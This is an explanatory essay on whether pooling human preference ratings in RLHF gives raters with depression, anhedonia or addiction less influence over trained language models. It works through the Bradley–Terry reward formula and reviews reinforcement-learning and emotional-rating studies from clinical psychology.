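# Whose feedback counts when raters differ in how strongly they respond to reward

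## How human feedback trains a model, and why a rater's response to reward might matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI language models on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. These people, called raters, may be paid workers or ordinary users. Developers usually pool many raters' judgments into one score that stands for what people in general prefer. Depression, anhedonia (a loss of interest or pleasure) and addiction can change how people respond to rewards, and perhaps how they rate a chatbot's replies. Pooling may therefore give people with these conditions less say over the finished model than their numbers would suggest, even though nobody chose that outcome.

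Suppose someone tells a chatbot that nothing has seemed worth doing for weeks, and the model produces two replies. The upbeat reply cheers the writer on and lists five small activities to try today. The plain reply acknowledges that the weeks sound hard and suggests telling a doctor if they go on. Five raters compare the two, and three pick the upbeat reply. One of the two who pick the plain reply has been depressed for several months. She finds the cheerfulness tiring, but the difference between the replies does not seem large to her, and she might well choose the other one if she saw the same pair next week. The training data includes all five picks but not her hesitation.

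### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the training into three stages. First, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good example replies from people. Second, they collect preference data by asking raters which of two or more replies is better, which is much easier for most people than writing an ideal reply. They then fit a reward model to these data. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reply's score. Third, they train the language model to produce replies that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

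Raters can often express more than which reply they prefer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, describes the usual forms of this feedback in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some early projects gave raters an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced each answer to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. A rater who can hardly tell two replies apart and a rater who finds one of them insulting then contribute one pick each.

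To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(β × gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The gap is the difference in value between A and B to the rater. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The remaining term, β, is the rater's choice consistency, or how reliably they pick the option they value more. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, the rater picks the better-liked reply 73% of the time, since σ(1) = 0.73. If β falls to 0.5, the figure drops to 62%, and at β = 0 the rater picks at random however large the gap. A rater with β = 1 and a gap of 0.5 also picks the better-liked reply 62% of the time. Picks alone therefore cannot show whether a rater chooses erratically or values the two replies almost equally. This ambiguity matters a good deal when the rater is depressed.

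Liu and colleagues write the formula without β, as is standard, which treats all raters as equally consistent. They also point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, because adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the predicted picks.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. The five raters above split three to two for the upbeat reply, so the best fit scores it ln(3/2), or about 0.41, higher than the other reply. If the depressed rater had also picked the upbeat reply, the split would have been four to one and the gap ln(4), or about 1.39. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so no single pick changes the scores this much, but a habit shared by many raters can.

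The last stage of training can then magnify a small gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods as forms of collective decision, gives the formula for the ideal end point. Training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e raised to the gap divided by the penalty's strength. At a penalty strength of 0.2, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the upbeat reply by about 7.6, and a gap of 1.39 multiplies them by about 1,000. Practical training stops well short of this end point but shifts the odds in the same direction.

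Halpern and colleagues object that the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of one shared truth. That assumption is harmless when raters are checking whether a sum is correct, but when they are judging how to answer someone in low spirits, it means counting the depressed rater's preference for the plain reply as an error.

### The clinical terms

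Clinicians use "depression" more narrowly than most people do. For a diagnosis of major depressive disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, along with distress or trouble in daily life. One of the five must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure, so a person can meet the criteria without feeling sad. The other symptoms include changes in sleep and appetite, tiredness, poor concentration, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death.

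Anhedonia is reduced interest or pleasure. It is a symptom, not a diagnosis, and it also occurs in schizophrenia and addiction. Researchers often distinguish a weaker drive to seek pleasant things from a weaker enjoyment of them, since one can occur without the other.

The manual's term for addiction to alcohol or other drugs is substance use disorder. The diagnosis requires at least two of eleven signs within twelve months. The signs include craving, failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite harm. Six or more signs make the disorder severe, and many clinicians reserve the word "addiction" for severe cases. The manual places gambling disorder in the same chapter.

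Researchers who study reward in these conditions commonly estimate three quantities from a person's behaviour:

- Reward sensitivity (ρ) is how large a given reward is to the person who receives it.
- Learning rate is how far one outcome moves the person's expectation of the next.
- Choice consistency is the β of the formula above.

The estimates come mostly from simple games that people play for points or money. In that research, a reward is something good that happens to a person, whereas in AI training it is the number a reward model assigns to a reply. A rater who reads two replies wins nothing, apart from any satisfaction in reading a good one. Connecting the two kinds of reward requires assuming that people who respond weakly to points and money also feel less difference between two replies, or report it less reliably. The learning rate has no obvious role in a single comparison, where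 there is nothing yet to learn from, but it could affect how an ordinary user comes to regard a chatbot over weeks of use.

### How much current training relies on human preferences

Developers now mix human comparisons with judgments from AI models and with training on written principles, partly because collecting human comparisons well can cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Many teams new to the work use AI feedback instead. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with its collection methods.

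According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, "the vast majority" of alignment training for its Claude 4 models used ordinary chat-based RLHF data. The company has since added documents about Claude's constitution (a long statement of the values it wants the model to have), stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and worked examples of advice on ethical dilemmas. In January 2026 Anthropic explained that Claude also uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, the kind of judgment human raters supply. The training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may still include data from user feedback, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026).

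Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) both list "human-preference data" among the material for the later stages of training. OpenAI is less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, along with data from vendors and synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, but gives no share for preference judgments. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concentrates on reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and to follow written policies, and also gives no figure for human feedback.

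The chip maker Nvidia publishes more of its method, including how it combines human and AI judgments. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a language model, the developers used Nvidia's own collection of human comparisons, choices made by visitors to Arena, a public site where people compare replies from different models, and synthetic safety data. An AI judge trained on this kind of material then compared replies during training, reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of each before scoring it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such judges generalised better than traditional Bradley–Terry reward models, so the formula above no longer describes every system. Nvidia still collects preference data, and for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) the developers used new data to help train the model that teaches chat behaviour to the others.

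If the human comparisons used to train an AI judge under-represent what some group prefers, the judge may repeat the omission in far more comparisons than people ever made. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) raises a related possibility, that a slant in the labels could pass from one model to the next with no person involved. Written principles instead shift influence from all raters, whatever their health, to the people who write the principles. The more a developer relies on written principles, the less it matters how the raters' judgments are pooled.

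### The argument in four premises

The worry about depressed or addicted raters rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Depression, anhedonia and addiction change how people respond to reward.
2. The change carries over to how they rate AI replies.
3. Pooling the ratings then gives these people less influence than their headcount share.
4. That loss of influence is wrong.

A group's headcount share is the fraction of raters who belong to it, and its influence is how far its judgments move the fitted reward. The two can differ because an inconsistent rater's choices partly cancel out, while a consistent rater's choices add up.

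Evidence for one premise gives little support to the others. Someone may accept that depression blunts the response to winning money in a laboratory and still doubt that it alters a choice between two paragraphs of text. Depression could also alter a rater's choices without reducing their weight when ratings are pooled. If the depressed rater in the example firmly and consistently disliked upbeat replies, the majority would outvote her, as it outvoties any minority, but her judgments would count in full. A change in taste alone therefore does not support the argument, which requires raters' choices to have become flatter or noisier.

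There is some evidence that inconsistent raters affect the result, whatever makes them inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered highly inconsistent raters out of two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would not be expected to do that, and the researchers conclude that the inconsistency shifts ratings in a particular direction. They attribute it to people who have no real opinion, make one up on the spot, or read the same question differently. A depressed rater whose choices were inconsistent for other reasons could look much the same in the data, and this kind of filter would remove her too.

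Even if all of this were true, it wouldn't follow that it is wrong for some raters to have less influence. A developer who uses raters to check whether a reply contains a mistake has a good reason to give inconsistent ratings less weight. That reason is much weaker if the developer wants to know what people would like from a chatbot.

No study appears to have traced how a person's clinical state affects their influence on a trained model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk come closest, with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no data yet. They propose that sustained strain from rating work shifts raters' preferences towards replies that validate feelings immediately and delay advice. In one of their illustrations, strained raters make 20% of the judgments, and each of those judgments is 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of reply, so the pooled preference moves by three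 percentage points. If raters would otherwise split evenly between two replies, this adds about 0.12 to the fitted gap between them.

This worry differs from the one about depression in two ways. The job causes the strain, whereas depressed raters already have the condition when they start. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are also concerned with a shared slant that remains when ratings are pooled, while the argument above concerns preferences that pooling weakens. Their account helps explain why existing records cannot settle either question. Datasets open to researchers typically contain prompts, replies and raters' choices, often with timestamps. They less often identify raters reliably, and they usually lack measures of how raters were feeling. To test the argument about depression, a research team would need the same people to complete a symptom questionnaire, a reward-learning task and a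 long set of reply comparisons, some of them repeated. It could then fit a reward model with and without the depressed raters, and compare the difference between the two models with the depressed raters' share of all raters.

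## How depression, anhedonia and addiction change learning from reward

Researchers use the probabilistic reward task, among others, to study reward in depression. A cartoon face without a mouth appears on a screen, and then a mouth either 13 mm or 11.5 mm long flashes for a tenth of a second. The participant presses one key for the long mouth and another for the short one. The lengths are so similar that people are often unsure which they saw.

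A correct answer earns money 75% of the time for one mouth, called "rich", and only 30% of the time for the other, called "lean". Wrong answers neither earn nor lose money. Participants know that they should win as much as they can, but nobody tells them that the two mouths pay differently. Over three blocks of 100 trials, healthy participants typically come to favour the key for the rich mouth when they are in doubt, which is sensible. Researchers call this tendency response bias and use it to measure how strongly past rewards influence a person's choices.

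People with depression or anhedonia tend to develop a weaker bias toward the key that pays. The money may mean less to them, or they may be slower to learn which key pays. Only the first explanation would matter much for a rater, because a rater has nothing to learn in a single comparison of two replies.

### Reward sensitivity, learning rate and choice consistency

To tell the explanations apart, researchers fit an equation to each person's choices. It assumes that people carry an expectation, Q, of what each option will bring, and revise it after every outcome:

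Q ← Q + ε(ρr − Q)

The reward, r, is 1 if it arrives and 0 if it does not, and ρ is the person's reward sensitivity. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected. The learning rate, ε, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction of that error added to the expectation. Suppose ρ is 2, ε is 0.1 and the expectation, Q, starts at 0. A first reward raises Q to 0.2 and a second raises it to 0.38. If the next trial brings no reward, Q falls to 0.342.

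When an option gives a reward with probability p, the person's expectation moves towards ρp, because at that level the increases and decreases from new outcomes cancel out on average. The learning rate ε affects only how quickly the expectation approaches this level. Starting from zero, the average expectation after n outcomes is ρp(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ).

The table below shows what this means in a simplified game with two options that give a reward 75% and 30% of the time. The choice probabilities come from applying the logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model to the average gap between the two expectations, with choice consistency set to 1.

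| Learner | Chance of choosing the better option after 10 outcomes from each | After 50 outcomes from each |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2, ε = 0.1 | 64% | 71% |
| Half the reward sensitivity (ρ = 1, ε = 0.1) | 57% | 61% |
| Half the learning rate (ρ = 2, ε = 0.05) | 59% | 70% |

After ten outcomes, the person who cares less about the reward and the person who learns slowly look almost the same. After fifty, the slow learner has nearly caught up with a typical learner, while the person who cares less has levelled off well below. Only the later trials separate them, and real choices are so erratic that researchers need a lot of data to see the difference. With too little data, a model that underestimates reward sensitivity and overestimates the learning rate, or the reverse, can predict the choices almost as well as one with the correct values.

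Choice consistency is even harder to separate from reward sensitivity. In this simplified game, choices depend only on consistency multiplied by the gap in value between the options, so more play can't separate the two. The same ambiguity affects raters' picks. Many studies therefore estimate a single number for both. Some authors call it reward sensitivity and others call it reinforcement sensitivity or inverse temperature, so papers that seem to disagree are sometimes using different names for much the same thing. A low value could mean that the person cares less about the outcome, and so may have less at stake, or that they choose less consistently.

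### Depression and anhedonia

In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (2013), Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to 392 sessions of the probabilistic reward task. The 313 participants, drawn from six experiments, included people who were depressed or had recovered from depression, and healthy volunteers under stress or on a drug that acts on the brain chemical dopamine. The model had a separate term for how well each person followed the instruction to report the mouth they saw, so that carelessness would not be mistaken for low reward sensitivity.

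Among the 255 participants with a full set of questionnaires, those who scored higher on a scale of anhedonic depression had lower reward sensitivity, but their scores were not linked to learning rate. The estimates of reward sensitivity and learning rate were correlated at −0.41, partly because of the trade-off described above, so the researchers checked whether the trade-off could have produced the result. They simulated the whole dataset 70 times and repeated the analysis on each copy. In these simulations, anhedonia was usually linked to reward sensitivity (median p-value 0.04) but usually not to learning rate (0.71). The dopamine drug, by contrast, mainly lowered the learning rate, though that finding comes from only 24 volunteers.

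The evidence was much weaker when the researchers compared 23 people in an episode of depression with 25 matched controls. The data strongly favoured a group difference in reward sensitivity over one in learning rate, but neither model did clearly better than one with no group difference. A second questionnaire measure of anhedonia also showed no reliable link with reward sensitivity. The study found a gradual trend across people with more or less anhedonia, which gives little reason to expect a typical depressed person to differ from a typical healthy one.

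In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite. They had 69 participants with depression and 32 without choose repeatedly between two abstract pictures, one of which brought the better outcome 75% of the time. Among the depressed participants, those with more anhedonia learned more slowly from rewards but were more sensitive to the difference between large and small ones. Neither effect was linked to the depression diagnosis itself, and both links to anhedonia disappeared when the researchers included the participants without depression.

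Part of the conflict may come from what the two teams measured. In the mouth task, participants either receive money or don't. In Brown and colleagues' reward trials, every choice paid something, and their sensitivity term describes how much better a large payment seems than a small one. Someone could respond weakly to winning money and still strongly prefer a large payment to a small one. Brown and colleagues suggest that earlier studies included people with milder anhedonia or had too few patients to examine differences in severity. The conflict could also come from the trade-off between the estimates of learning rate and sensitivity, since a slightly wrong fit would produce the same pattern of slow learning and high sensitivity. However, Brown and colleagues' checks indicated that their method could estimate the two separately.

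The direction of this result does not fit the argument about raters. Brown and colleagues' model has no separate term for choice consistency, so a higher sensitivity score means that a person's choices follow the difference between outcomes more closely. If the most anhedonic depressed people rated chatbot replies in the same way, they would pick the reply they preferred more consistently than other depressed people, and pooling the ratings would not weaken their influence.

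The average difference between patients and controls is small. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined 27 articles covering 3,085 people, of whom 1,242 had a mood or anxiety disorder. In a conventional meta-analysis, patients' choice consistency was 0.215 standard deviations lower than controls'. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen patient would be less consistent than a randomly chosen control about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

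Even that modest gap may come from the way the studies were combined. The original teams used different games and equations, and no quantity appeared in all 27 articles. Pike and Robinson therefore took the published equation and estimates for each participant and simulated how that person would have played five standard games. They then fitted the same set of equations to all the simulated choices. The difference in choice consistency shrank to 0.003 standard deviations. In this analysis, patients learned slightly more from punishments than controls did (0.107) and very slightly less from rewards (−0.021).

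Pike and Robinson do not treat the near-zero figure as settled. Their procedure was worse at recovering differences in sensitivity than differences in learning, and the gap in consistency grew when they adjusted for study quality. The intervals around their simulated results are extremely narrow because there are millions of those results, so they poorly reflect the uncertainty from studying about 3,000 people. Any errors in the original estimates also carry over to the simulated players. The patients included people with anxiety disorders, which may hide an effect specific to anhedonia.

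If depressed people's stronger learning from punishment carried over to everyday chatbot use, one bad answer might lower their opinion of a chatbot more than it would lower another user's. That would make their feedback more negative, but not necessarily less consistent.

Two recent studies examined anhedonia directly and had different results. Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, tested 155 people aged 16 to 25, most of them without a diagnosis of depression. The rewards were photographs, with a puppy as a large reward and an adult dog as a small one. Participants with more consummatory anhedonia, meaning less enjoyment of pleasant things while they are happening, made noisier choices. The correlation was only about 0.16 and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Each participant made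 just 25 choices in the reward part of the game, which is few for estimating how noisy a person's choices are. Learning rates were not linked to anhedonia or depression.

Sahni and colleagues also asked participants how much they liked looking at the puppies, on a scale from 0 to 100. This is closer to a rater's work than a learning game is, and the results were firmer. Liking fell as consummatory anhedonia rose (a correlation of 0.19 in size), and the link was stronger for anticipatory anhedonia, or looking forward to things less (0.31). Both links remained significant after correction, but the weaker one accounts for less than 4% of the variation in liking. A lower rating for puppies also does not imply a weaker preference for puppies over dogs, and raters comparing two chatbot replies record only their preference.

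Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, expected people with high anhedonia to be less sensitive to reward, but found no such reduction. They screened 1,000 people online and recruited 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with very little. Participants made 200 choices among three options, each with a chance of a win and a chance of a loss that drifted over time. Estimated reward sensitivity was slightly higher in the anhedonic group, at 5.89 against 5.53, and the data favoured no difference by a factor of about five. Adding a term for random lapses did not change this result.

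The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed one the size of Pike and Robinson's conventional estimate. The researchers also did not record participants' diagnoses or medication. The choice of game may also matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis, led by Halahakoon, that put the impairment in depression at 0.64 standard deviations for reward bias but 0.35 for reinforcement learning. A task in which people gradually lean towards the better-paying key without being sure what they saw may detect an impairment that a more deliberate game misses. Comparing two paragraphs of text seems more like the deliberate game.

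The evidence against a general problem with learning is stronger. In eight experiments with 820 people, most of them recruited online, participants learned to predict the attacks of a cartoon predator, and some also learned which of two patterns gave rewards. They adjusted their learning sensibly when conditions changed, but neither their learning rates nor their performance was systematically related to the symptoms that anxiety and depression share. In the main set of experiments, the correlation between those symptoms and average learning rate was −0.04. The participants did not come from clinics, and the predator game measures how fast people learn about threats more than how much they value rewards. The results are therefore evidence against theories of slow or excessive learning, but have little bearing on Huys and colleagues' finding on reward sensitivity.

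### Addiction

In addiction, a person's response to the drug may grow stronger while their response to other rewards weakens. Someone may work hard to get a drink but take little pleasure in a good meal or an evening with friends. According to one long-standing theory, repeated use makes the brain respond more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, and some researchers add that other rewards become less appealing. For most chatbot replies, the response to other rewards is what matters, although a comparison of two answers about how to handle a craving could be an exception. The experiments discussed here used money or smiley faces, so they cannot show how participants respond to the drug itself.

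*The relationship between regular substance use and cost comparisons* (Ruiz, Paskewitz and Baskin-Sommers, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on choice consistency. The researchers asked 137 adults in and around New Haven, Connecticut, to choose between two cards 200 times. Each card carried a possible loss of one to five dollars, and one card was more likely to lose than the other, so choosing well meant weighing the size of each loss against its probability. The researchers also added up the years each person had used each substance at least three times a week.

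People with more years of regular use were less likely to repeat a choice that had just saved them from a loss, and by the researchers' estimates they acted less consistently on what they had learned. Years of use were not reliably linked to how fast they learned or how sensitive they were to the size of losses. The pattern of choices held when the researchers controlled for working memory, flexible attention and impulsivity. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a weaker response to non-drug rewards might explain it, since escaping a loss may hardly register as a success, but their experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from plain inconsistency.

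A comparison of patients with controls gives some idea of how large such a difference might be. In *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested 83 people with substance use disorders and 48 healthy controls twice, a year apart. Most of the patients were in treatment at the start. Participants played short games in which they had 16 tries to find the best of three options. At the first test, the patients' choice consistency averaged 2.20, about 14% lower than the controls' 2.57. A rater who picked one reply 73% of the time would pick it about 70% of the time if their consistency fell by the same proportion. The groups did not differ in reward sensitivity, which the study's model estimates separately.

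A year later, the gap in consistency was smaller, and Smith and colleagues' main analysis did not support a lasting difference. It did support a lasting difference in learning from losses, with patients learning more slowly both times. The patients had scored lower on a reading test used as a rough measure of earlier intelligence, but patients in a smaller sample matched on that test also learned more slowly from losses.

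In *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder*, Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2021) also found reduced learning from losses in two samples of people actively using cocaine or amphetamines. The patients seemed to value money about as much as the controls did, since the two groups gave similar answers when asked how willing they would be to pick up a 50-pence coin from the floor. In the first sample, 44 men with cocaine use disorder also scored lower than 41 controls on choice consistency, which Lim and colleagues call reinforcement sensitivity. In the second, which had only 18 people in each group, the estimate was also lower for the patients but too uncertain to establish a difference. Stimulant use is not the only possible explanation for the gap, since many of the men in the first sample also depended on opiates and had lower verbal IQ scores than the controls.

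An earlier study by Kanen and colleagues found that people with stimulant use disorder learned faster from punishment than controls did, whereas Lim and colleagues found slower learning. The options in Kanen's game sometimes swapped values, so a participant who overreacted to one bad outcome would often abandon a good choice. Lim and colleagues think this explains the different results. They still found slower learning when they applied Kanen's model to their own data.

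Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2023), in *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, also used a game in which the options swapped, with smiley and sad faces as feedback. They compared 20 people with cocaine use disorder, 18 with gambling disorder and 18 controls. The cocaine group did not differ from the controls on any of the estimated quantities. The gambling group was less inclined than the controls to stick with the same picture whatever the outcome, but this was its only difference and it met only a lenient statistical standard. A study with groups this small can reliably detect only very large differences, of around 0.9 standard deviations, so it does not rule out the modest gap in consistency that Smith and colleagues first saw.

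In addiction, the evidence is stronger for slower learning from bad outcomes than for inconsistent choice, but inconsistent choice would matter more for raters. The evidence for inconsistent choice is uneven, and none of these studies tested whether people who choose erratically between losing cards also choose erratically between pieces of text.

### Differences within a diagnosis and over time

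A diagnosis is a poor guide to how a person responds to reward. Two people can both meet the criteria for major depression while sharing only one symptom, and one of them may have no anhedonia. Brown and colleagues found their links with reward learning only when they looked at how severe depressed people's anhedonia was. Diagnoses also overlap. Of the 83 people with substance use disorders whom Smith and colleagues followed, 43 had also had major depression at some point, so a difference between that group and healthy controls could partly reflect depression.

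The response may also change as symptoms come and go. Huys and colleagues studied 85 currently healthy people, some of whom had been depressed before, and found no significant effect of that history on reward sensitivity or learning rate. They concluded that both reflect a person's present state more than a lasting trait. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the people who had recovered showed a weak tendency towards lower reward sensitivity.

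Treatment offers a better test because it follows the same people over time. In Brown and colleagues' study, 28 of the depressed participants completed twelve weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, and then played the game again. Those whose symptoms improved most also had the largest increases in their rate of learning from rewards. This result only just met the researchers' statistical threshold, and reward sensitivity did not change reliably with symptoms. Drugs can shift the estimates within hours. In Lim and colleagues' second sample, a single dose of either of two drugs that act on dopamine improved learning from losses in the stimulant users but impaired it in the healthy controls.

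In addiction, some differences in learning seem to persist after the worst symptoms ease. Between Smith and colleagues' two tests, the patients' average score on a ten-point scale of drug problems fell from 7.6 to 2.7, yet they still learned more slowly from losses. The link Ruiz and colleagues found with years of use does not clearly show a lasting effect, because their measure did not separate people who still used drugs from those who had stopped. Individual scores also changed considerably over time. In Smith and colleagues' study, the agreement between a person's estimates a year apart ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement.

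The first premise of the argument about raters therefore holds only in a weak form. Some people with these conditions respond to reward differently, but the differences are small on average, researchers dispute which part of the response changes, and a past diagnosis is weak evidence of how someone responds today. To find out whether a particular rater's choices had become flatter or noisier, a developer would have to measure them around the time of the rating, preferably with the same kind of material, rather than rely on the rater's medical history.

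## How depression changes the ratings people give and what they want from AI

The games in the last section show how people learn from wins and losses, but a rater reads two replies and decides which is better. Psychologists and health officials have asked people with depression or poor mental health to rate things directly, including spoken words, music, their own children and the hospitals that treated them. Some differences between their ratings and other people's disappear when a person compares two things, so only the differences that remain support the argument about raters.

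### A lower average, a narrower range or a different order

Suppose that when she is well, the depressed rater from the opening example would give the upbeat reply 7 out of 10 and the plain reply 5. Depression could lower both ratings by the same amount, shifting her average. It could bring the ratings closer together, compressing her range. It could also reverse their order, so that she prefers the plain reply. In the table below, her ratings are the values in the Bradley–Terry formula, with choice consistency set to 1.

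| Ratings | Upbeat reply | Plain reply | Gap | Chance of picking the upbeat reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When well | 7 | 5 | 2 | 88% |
| Shifted average | 5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Compressed range | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Different order | 5 | 7 | −2 | 12% |

A rater who prefers the more upbeat of two replies will still pick it if depression shifts both scores by the same amount, because the gap between them stays the same. If depression narrows the range of her scores, her picks become less reliable if she feels less difference between the replies, but don't change if she is only avoiding the ends of the scale. With either a shift or a narrower range, she still favours the upbeat reply. What she is asking for changes only if she ranks the replies in a different order.

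If depression dulls pleasant and unpleasant reactions unequally, it can change the order of a rater's scores as well as compress their range. Suppose that when a rater is well, the upbeat reply's cheerfulness adds three points to its score and its unrequested list of activities subtracts two. The upbeat reply then scores one point higher than a plain reply that has neither. If depression halves her pleasure in the cheerfulness but leaves her annoyance at the list unchanged, the upbeat reply scores half a point lower than the plain one.

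### Ratings of words, voices and pictures

Psychologists have proposed that depression might weaken reactions to pleasant things, strengthen reactions to unpleasant things, or weaken reactions to both. Bylsma and colleagues (2008), in *A meta-analysis of emotional reactivity in major depressive disorder*, combined 19 laboratory studies and found support for the third possibility. Depressed people's reactions were 0.53 standard deviations weaker than healthy people's for pleasant material and 0.25 weaker for unpleasant material. This means a randomly chosen depressed person would react less to pleasant material than a randomly chosen healthy person about 65% of the time. The results were similar for reported feelings, expressions and bodily responses.

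The reduction for pleasant material is more than twice the gap in choice consistency that Pike and Robinson found in their conventional meta-analysis, so an effect of depression may be easier to detect in ratings than in learning games. The unequal reductions could also change the order of some preferences, as in the example of the cheerful reply. However, these studies measured reactions and did not ask people to choose.

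Schlipf, Batra and colleagues (2013), in *Judgment of emotional information expressed by prosody and semantics*, used material somewhat closer to text. They played spoken German adjectives to 23 patients with depression and 22 healthy controls, who rated either the word's meaning or the tone of voice from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). Patients rated positive words 1.80 on average, compared with 2.38 among controls. They also rated neutral words slightly lower (−0.10 against 0.21), but the two groups rated negative words almost identically (−2.22 and −2.20).

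The distance between positive and negative words was therefore about 12% smaller for the patients. If a rater's gaps between replies shrank by the same proportion, she would pick a reply about 71% of the time instead of 73%. Even this small effect is uncertain, because the test of whether the group difference depended on word type was not significant. The data therefore cannot clearly separate a compressed range from a general shift downwards. All the patients were taking antidepressants and receiving cognitive behavioural therapy, either of which could have affected their ratings. Both groups still ranked positive words above neutral ones and neutral words above negative ones.

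A recent study suggests that depression shifts the emotional ratings people give. In *Emotional Responses and Emotion Regulation in Drug-Free Women with Major Depressive Disorder*, İşman Haznedaroğlu, Sungur and Gönül (2026) showed two sets of photographs to 86 women who were not taking medication, 46 with depression and 40 without. Each set contained 50 strongly pleasant or strongly unpleasant pictures, with calmer ones before and after. At several points, the women rated how much happiness, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise they felt. The depressed women reported less happiness and more of every other emotion throughout. But after the researchers adjusted for how each woman felt at the start, the two groups responded similarly to the pleasant pictures.

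The unpleasant pictures produced more disgust, anger and fear in the depressed women than in the others, the opposite of what Bylsma and colleagues found. If the same happened with chatbot replies, a depressed rater might reject an irritating or alarming reply more consistently than other raters would. But the women rated their own feelings after a long run of pictures, not the pictures themselves. The groups were also small. A simple comparison between groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the researchers could have missed a reduction in the response to pleasant pictures as large as the one in the meta-analysis.

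These studies give good evidence that depressed people report less pleasant feelings on average, and weaker evidence that their reactions span a narrower range. Sahni and colleagues found that people with more anhedonia gave puppies lower liking ratings, which could reflect either change.

### Choosing sad music

People who react to things in the same way can still want different things. In *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, Arens and Stangier (2020) played six short instrumental clips (two happy, two neutral and two sad) to 50 people with depression and 50 without. Each participant picked one to hear in full later and rated how happy and how sad each clip had made them feel.

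The groups' emotional reactions to the clips did not differ significantly, but their choices did. Of the depressed participants, 51% chose a sad clip and 33% a happy one, compared with 32% and 50% of the others. Among those who picked sad music, the depressed participants more often said that it made them feel like themselves, while the others mostly said that it made them feel good. The two groups seem to rank the clips differently, without the compressed range that the argument about raters requires.

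The difference is modest, though. Each person made only one choice, and half the depressed participants chose something other than sad music. When Arens and Stangier asked people what they generally wanted to feel in daily life, both groups wanted happiness far more than sadness. The depressed group's average for wanting sadness was 1.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.1 for the others.

People choose sad music for reasons similar to those someone might have for preferring the plain reply. In *Music Use for Mood Regulation*, six of seven young people with tendencies to depression described using music that matched their mood, often for comfort, and one said it felt "like someone understands". Some of this preference may come from a passing mood. According to *The role of active music making in fostering resilience*, people whom experimenters have put in a sad mood tend to judge happy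 music inappropriate or ineffective for cheering them up. In Arens and Stangier's study, however, the groups still differed after the researchers accounted for how happy and sad participants felt beforehand.

A developer would have to know that a preference formed in depression exists before deciding whether it should count as much as one formed in health.

### Are low ratings distorted or accurate?

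When a depressed person's ratings differ from other people's, it can be hard to tell whether depression distorted them. Psychologists have debated this for decades in the case of mothers, because depressed mothers tend to report more behaviour problems in their children than other mothers do. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, low mood leads them to exaggerate. Richters and Pellegrini (1989), in *Depressed mothers' judgments about their children*, objected that reporting more problems doesn't by itself show exaggeration, since the mothers may be describing their children accurately. They compared mothers' ratings with teachers' ratings of the same children. Richters (1992), in *Depressed mothers as informants about their children*, reviewed the research and proposed standards for judging claims of distortion.

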